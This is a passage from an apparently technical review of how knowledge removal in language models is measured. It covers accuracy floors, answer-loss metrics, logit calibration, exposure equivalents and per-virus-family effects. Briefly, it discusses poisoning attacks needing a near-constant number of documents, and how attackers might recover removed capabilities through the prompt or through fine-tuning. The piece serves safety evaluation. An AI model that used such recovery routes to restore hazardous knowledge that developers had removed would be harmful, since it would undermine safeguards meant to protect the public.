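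Accuracy can fail to show a removal at all when the baseline model already scores near chance. Rathi and Radford tried the same tests on smaller models and found that even the unfiltered ones did too poorly for the results to be informative. In early experiments, 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on ordinary web pages also did badly, so they switched to educational pages. Shilov and colleagues couldn't get meaningful results from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, for the same reason. Accuracy can measure the size of a removal only if the baseline scores well above chance and the treated model still scores somewhat above chance.

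Free-form answers have no such floor. Rathi and Radford also trained the models to chat, asked them common medical questions from the HealthSearchQA dataset, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. According to the paper's main text, token filtering made answers 10 times less correct and 4 times less relevant and coherent than the baseline's. A figure caption instead gives "up to" 20 times for correctness and 3 times for the other two. Document filtering had a smaller effect, so this test showed a difference between the two methods that MedMCQA couldn't. Neither method did much harm to answers to general instructions.

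The answers also show different kinds of failure. One described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria", and others repeated themselves or didn't address the question. Some were fluent but false, such as one that listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. You can't tell from a loss whether a model produces nonsense or plausible falsehoods, although the falsehoods could do more harm to an ordinary user who trusted them.

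### The probability of the correct answer

Glarou and Jaggi avoid the floor by measuring the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. They give it the question without answer choices, then compute its average loss per token on the text of the correct answer. They use four sets of medical questions, almost 23,000 questions in total, and give each set equal weight. They average the results over four checkpoints from the last 10% of training to reduce noise.

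Measuring loss on correct answers works even at 113 million parameters, where accuracy may be close to chance for every model. Document filtering raised this loss by 1.39 nats, and token filtering raised it by 2.39. On average (geometric mean), the document-filtered model gave each token of the correct answer about 25% of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it, and the token-filtered model gave it about 9% of that probability.

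A model can give the correct answer a low probability and still pick it out. Suppose that an unfiltered model gives the right drug a probability of 20% and a wrong one 5%. If unlearning makes every drug name a hundred times less probable, the right one falls to 0.2% and the wrong one to 0.05%. The loss on the right answer has risen by 4.6 nats, but the model still rates it four times as probable as the wrong one and would do just as well on a multiple-choice exam. This is a particular risk with methods that make all of a subject's vocabulary less probable. If a model is large enough to take the exam, researchers should therefore report its accuracy as well as its loss.

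### High losses that a small correction removes

SGTM has a related problem, because deleting the reserved parameters can leave some tokens with extremely low probabilities. Shilov and colleagues therefore adjust the scores of individual tokens before measuring most of their losses, a step they call logit calibration. If a token has a probability of one in a billion, each occurrence adds 20.7 nats to the total loss. If 2% of the tokens in the Spanish test stories were like this, they would add 0.41 nats to the average loss. Calibration could raise their probability to one in a thousand and reduce that contribution to 0.14 nats, without teaching the model any Spanish grammar.

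Because the calibration gives the retain loss 100 times the weight of the forget loss, it will raise the retain loss by 0.01 nats only if the forget loss falls by more than 1 nat. The calibration uses forget-domain text even for filtered models, so every model gets some information about which Spanish tokens are common. That seems fair, since an attacker could get the same information from a small amount of Spanish. Loss that is still high after calibration is better evidence of missing knowledge than high loss before calibration.

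For leakage, Shilov and colleagues left both the SGTM models and the reference models uncalibrated, because they wanted fewer settings to choose and a simpler comparison between model sizes. This is consistent, but it may still bias the result. An ordinary model trained on very little Spanish also gives Spanish tokens very low probabilities, so calibration would probably lower the reference curve most at small exposures. These invented figures show what could happen:

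| Spanish tokens in training | Reference loss before calibration | Reference loss after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 million | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 10 million | 4.0 | 3.9 |

Suppose an SGTM model has an uncalibrated loss of 5.0, which gives an exposure equivalent of 1 million tokens. If calibration lowers its loss by 0.5 nats, as it does for the matching reference model, the exposure equivalent stays the same. It rises to about 3.2 million tokens if calibration lowers the loss by 0.8 nats, and falls to about 250,000 if calibration lowers it by only 0.2 nats. Both estimates are interpolated on a logarithmic axis for tokens.

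Calibration seems more likely to raise the exposure equivalents than to lower them. The SGTM model processes labelled Spanish with its reserved parameters active, then loses those parameters and gets no further training on Spanish to compensate. The reference models lose no parameters, so calibration probably helps them less at the same raw loss. If so, the published equivalents are too low. But labelled Spanish also updates SGTM's embeddings, which may keep the probabilities of Spanish tokens reasonable and reduce the error. Repeating the conversion with calibrated losses would settle the question and take little computation, because calibration adjusts only 50,257 numbers per model.

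### Which words a model can no longer predict

Even a well-calibrated average can hide very different patterns across tokens. A forget loss might rise by 0.5 nats because every token became 0.5 nats harder to predict, which leaves each correct token with about 61% of its former probability. The same rise could also occur because 5% of tokens became 10 nats harder to predict and the rest didn't change, in which case the model almost never predicts that 5%.

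Shilov and colleagues checked for the second pattern by plotting the losses of individual tokens in their biology test articles. SGTM had more tokens with moderately high losses than the filtered models, but no long tail of extreme losses. They take this as evidence that the method removed biology knowledge broadly. However, they plotted the losses after calibration, which is meant to eliminate extreme values. The comparison with the filtered models is still fair because they calibrated those models too, but the plot can't show whether the deletion produced extreme losses before calibration.

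Roland and colleagues looked at individual sentences, one each for virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. They shaded each token according to how much its loss rose when they removed the relevant capability by switching off its module. Loss rose most on technical terms, such as "latency" and "viral" in the virology sentence and "fission" and "scission" in the nuclear one. It hardly changed on grammatical words and general vocabulary. Switching the module back on returned the technical terms to nearly their normal losses.

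The two findings may be compatible, because an increase that affects only a few words in each sentence can affect many tokens across thousands of articles without making any one token extremely improbable. The evidence is also uneven, because Shilov and colleagues analysed a whole test set, whereas Roland and colleagues chose their three sentences to illustrate the effect.

If the increase in loss falls mainly on technical terms, averaging over whole articles dilutes it. In a sentence of 20 tokens, four technical terms that are each 2 nats harder to predict raise the average loss by only 0.4 nats. A smaller ordinary model might have the same average loss because it is slightly worse at everything, including grammar. Converting loss into compute would give both models the same figure, although the filtered model is better at writing English and the ordinary one is probably better at virology.

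Samples of the models' writing show how misleading a compute ratio can be. Roland and colleagues gave their story models an opening in which a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. The baseline continued with a spaceship and a green alien. The filtered model, which had trained on no alien stories, wrote about a dancing broomstick and a small robot, and GRAM without its alien module wrote about tiny robots working in the fields. Neither continuation contained an alien, although filtering had a compute ratio of 0.78 and GRAM one of 0.77, averaged over the story topics they were meant to forget. Those ratios could be taken to mean that most of the capability remained. One sample from each model is only an illustration, and it can't show whether knowledge is missing or suppressed. The MaxEnt model also avoided aliens and wrote about a humming pantry, even though fine-tuning restores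 most of what MaxEnt suppresses.

### Averages over a whole domain

Differences between parts of the forget domain can matter more than differences between words. When Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data of their 3-billion-parameter model, Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the total increase in loss among families with at least 20 test sequences.

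Predictions of mutation effects are similarly uneven. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects, where 1 means the model put all mutations in the right order. Each assay is a set of laboratory measurements on one protein.

| Viral proteins | Assays | Average change in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Retroviridae | 6 | −0.342 |
| Flaviviridae | 3 | −0.294 |
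| Orthomyxoviridae | 9 | −0.018 |
| Siphoviridae | 5 | −0.010 |
| All viral assays | 31 | −0.124 |

The six Retroviridae assays account for about 53% of the total decline. Without them, the average change over the other 25 assays is about −0.07. Retroviridae is also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues are confident that the predictions got worse. The decline for Flaviviridae is almost as large, but it is based on three assays, and its 95% interval runs from −0.614 to +0.025.

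Orthomyxoviridae includes the influenza viruses, so a developer worried about influenza would get almost no protection from this filter, despite the clear average effect. A decline this small may mean that the filtered model learned to predict the family from non-viral proteins, or that the unfiltered model predicted the family too poorly for filtering to make it much worse. The second explanation fits the broader pattern. The unfiltered model was much better at Retroviridae than at any other family, with a loss of 1.05 nats compared with 1.64 for the next best, and families that it predicted well tended to lose more from filtering. The change in score alone can't distinguish between the two explanations, so researchers should also report the unfiltered model's score on each family.

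Converting an average into an exposure equivalent would make this unevenness harder to see. Suppose that a forget domain consists of two virus families, and that an ordinary model's loss on either family falls by 0.5 nats with each tenfold increase in training text about it. The baseline trained on 100 million tokens about each family. A treated model has the same loss as the baseline on the first family, but its loss on the second matches that of an ordinary model trained on only 100,000 tokens about it. The treated model's loss is therefore 1.5 nats higher than the baseline's on the second family, or 0.75 nats higher on average. An ordinary model with equal exposure to both families would have that average loss after training on about 3.2 million tokens about each, or 3% of the baseline's exposure. The developer would report a 97% reduction, even though the treated model performs as well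 as the baseline on the first family.

Researchers can fix this by measuring the loss on each part of the domain separately and converting each result with its own curve. They can use the same reference models for every curve if they know how much text about each part the models were trained on.

### A few documents on one subject

An average is even less informative about a single dangerous fact. Suppose a filter misses several documents about one dangerous procedure, and the model learns it. If passages about the procedure make up 2,000 tokens of a ten-million-token test set, and the model's loss on them falls from 4 nats to 1, the average forget loss falls by 0.0006 nats. This change is far too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs, so the exposure equivalent would hardly change.

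As mentioned earlier, Souly and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples* that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If this also held for documents that a filter misses, it would be a reason to report exposure equivalents, which are absolute amounts, alongside leakage and other ratios.

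But the result doesn't imply that a fixed number of documents can teach a model a whole subject. Poisoned documents can all train the model towards the same behaviour, so they reinforce each other. A few hundred virology papers that a filter missed would largely cover different topics and leave out most of the field. The closest parallel to poisoning is the case above, in which several missed documents describe one procedure. An exposure equivalent doesn't help there, and it would be better to test the model on the procedure directly.

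### Knowledge that comes from a prompt or from fine-tuning

Models with equal forget losses may also differ in how well they use information supplied in the prompt. According to Shilov and colleagues, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) argue that removing knowledge leaves a model vulnerable to attackers who put the missing information in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* found this weakness in filtered models, and Shilov and colleagues expect models trained with SGTM to have it too.

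Conversions into compute can be especially misleading about this risk. On medical text, Rathi and Radford's largest model with token removal, which has 1.8 billion parameters, matches a baseline of roughly 21 million parameters, if their reference curve extends that far. The 1.8-billion-parameter model would probably make much better use of a page from a medical textbook than that baseline would, because it is far better at reading English in general. The filtered models also retain some information about which text is medical. A linear probe on their activations distinguished medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as a probe on the baseline's, though their activations were much less useful for telling neurology from infectious disease.

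To measure this risk, researchers could give models and a baseline the same relevant reference material in the prompt and compare their performance. A filtered model that nearly matched the baseline would be dangerous when used by anyone who had the right documents, even if its exposure equivalent was zero.

Fine-tuning can bring out knowledge that a model already has, which researchers call elicitation. Roland and colleagues' fine-tuning test is an example, and they cite Donoway and colleagues (2025), *Quantifying elicitation of latent capabilities in language models*, among the work behind it. They report the test's result as a compute ratio too, so elicitation can be used together with equivalents. It changes which loss they convert, and the resulting figure describes what an attacker could obtain with a given amount of text, including anything the model learned from that text.

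### The same gap in loss on two curves

Most of these problems lie in the loss itself, so reporting it in nats wouldn't solve them. Raw losses also have a weakness of their own: the same gap can represent very different amounts of learning. Roland and colleagues note that the amount depends on both the difficulty of the domain and the size of the model. Converting the loss to an equivalent amount of training data does address this weakness.

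Suppose a developer wants to remove two subjects, a niche programming language and cybersecurity, and the baseline trained on 40 million tokens of each. For both subjects, the loss of ordinary models follows the formula introduced earlier, *L(D) = A·(D + D₀)^(−b)*, with *b* = 0.1. The subjects differ in *D₀*, the amount of forget-domain text that the retain data is worth. General text teaches a model little about the programming language but a lot about cybersecurity, so *D₀* is 1 million tokens for the first and 100 million for the second. *A* is set for each subject so that the baseline's loss is 2.00. These numbers are invented, but Roland and colleagues' forget ratios for Lisp and cybersecurity suggest a contrast of this kind.

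The treated model has a loss of 2.05 on both subjects:

| | Programming language | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with 40 million tokens (baseline) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Loss of the treated model | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Loss with no forget-domain text | 2.90 | 2.07 |
| Exposure equivalent of the treated model | 31 million tokens | 9 million tokens |

Measured in nats, the intervention looks equally weak on both subjects. The exposure equivalents show that the treated model performs as well on the programming language as an ordinary model trained on more than three-quarters of the available text, but only as well on security as one trained on less than a quarter. A developer who saw only the losses might try to improve the removal of both, although little knowledge of security remains.

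The same gap in loss also corresponds to different slowdowns at different model sizes. If losses follow a power law in compute with *b* = 0.05, a gap of 0.2 nats is a 3.6-fold slowdown for a small model with a baseline loss of 3, but a 6.7-fold slowdown for a larger model with a baseline loss of 2. A method that produced the same gap at both sizes would therefore be more effective on the larger model, as measured by slowdown.

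Researchers can also make domains comparable with one perfectly filtered model and no reference curve. They divide the loss gap between the treated model and the baseline by the loss gap between the filtered model and the baseline. In the example, the treated model has moved about 6% of the way to the zero-exposure loss on the programming language and 73% of the way on security. But these percentages still measure changes in loss rather than exposure. On the programming language, the exposure equivalent has fallen by 22%, even though the loss has moved only 6% of the way. A developer would still need the curve to find out how much text a filter could miss before it did worse than the treated model.
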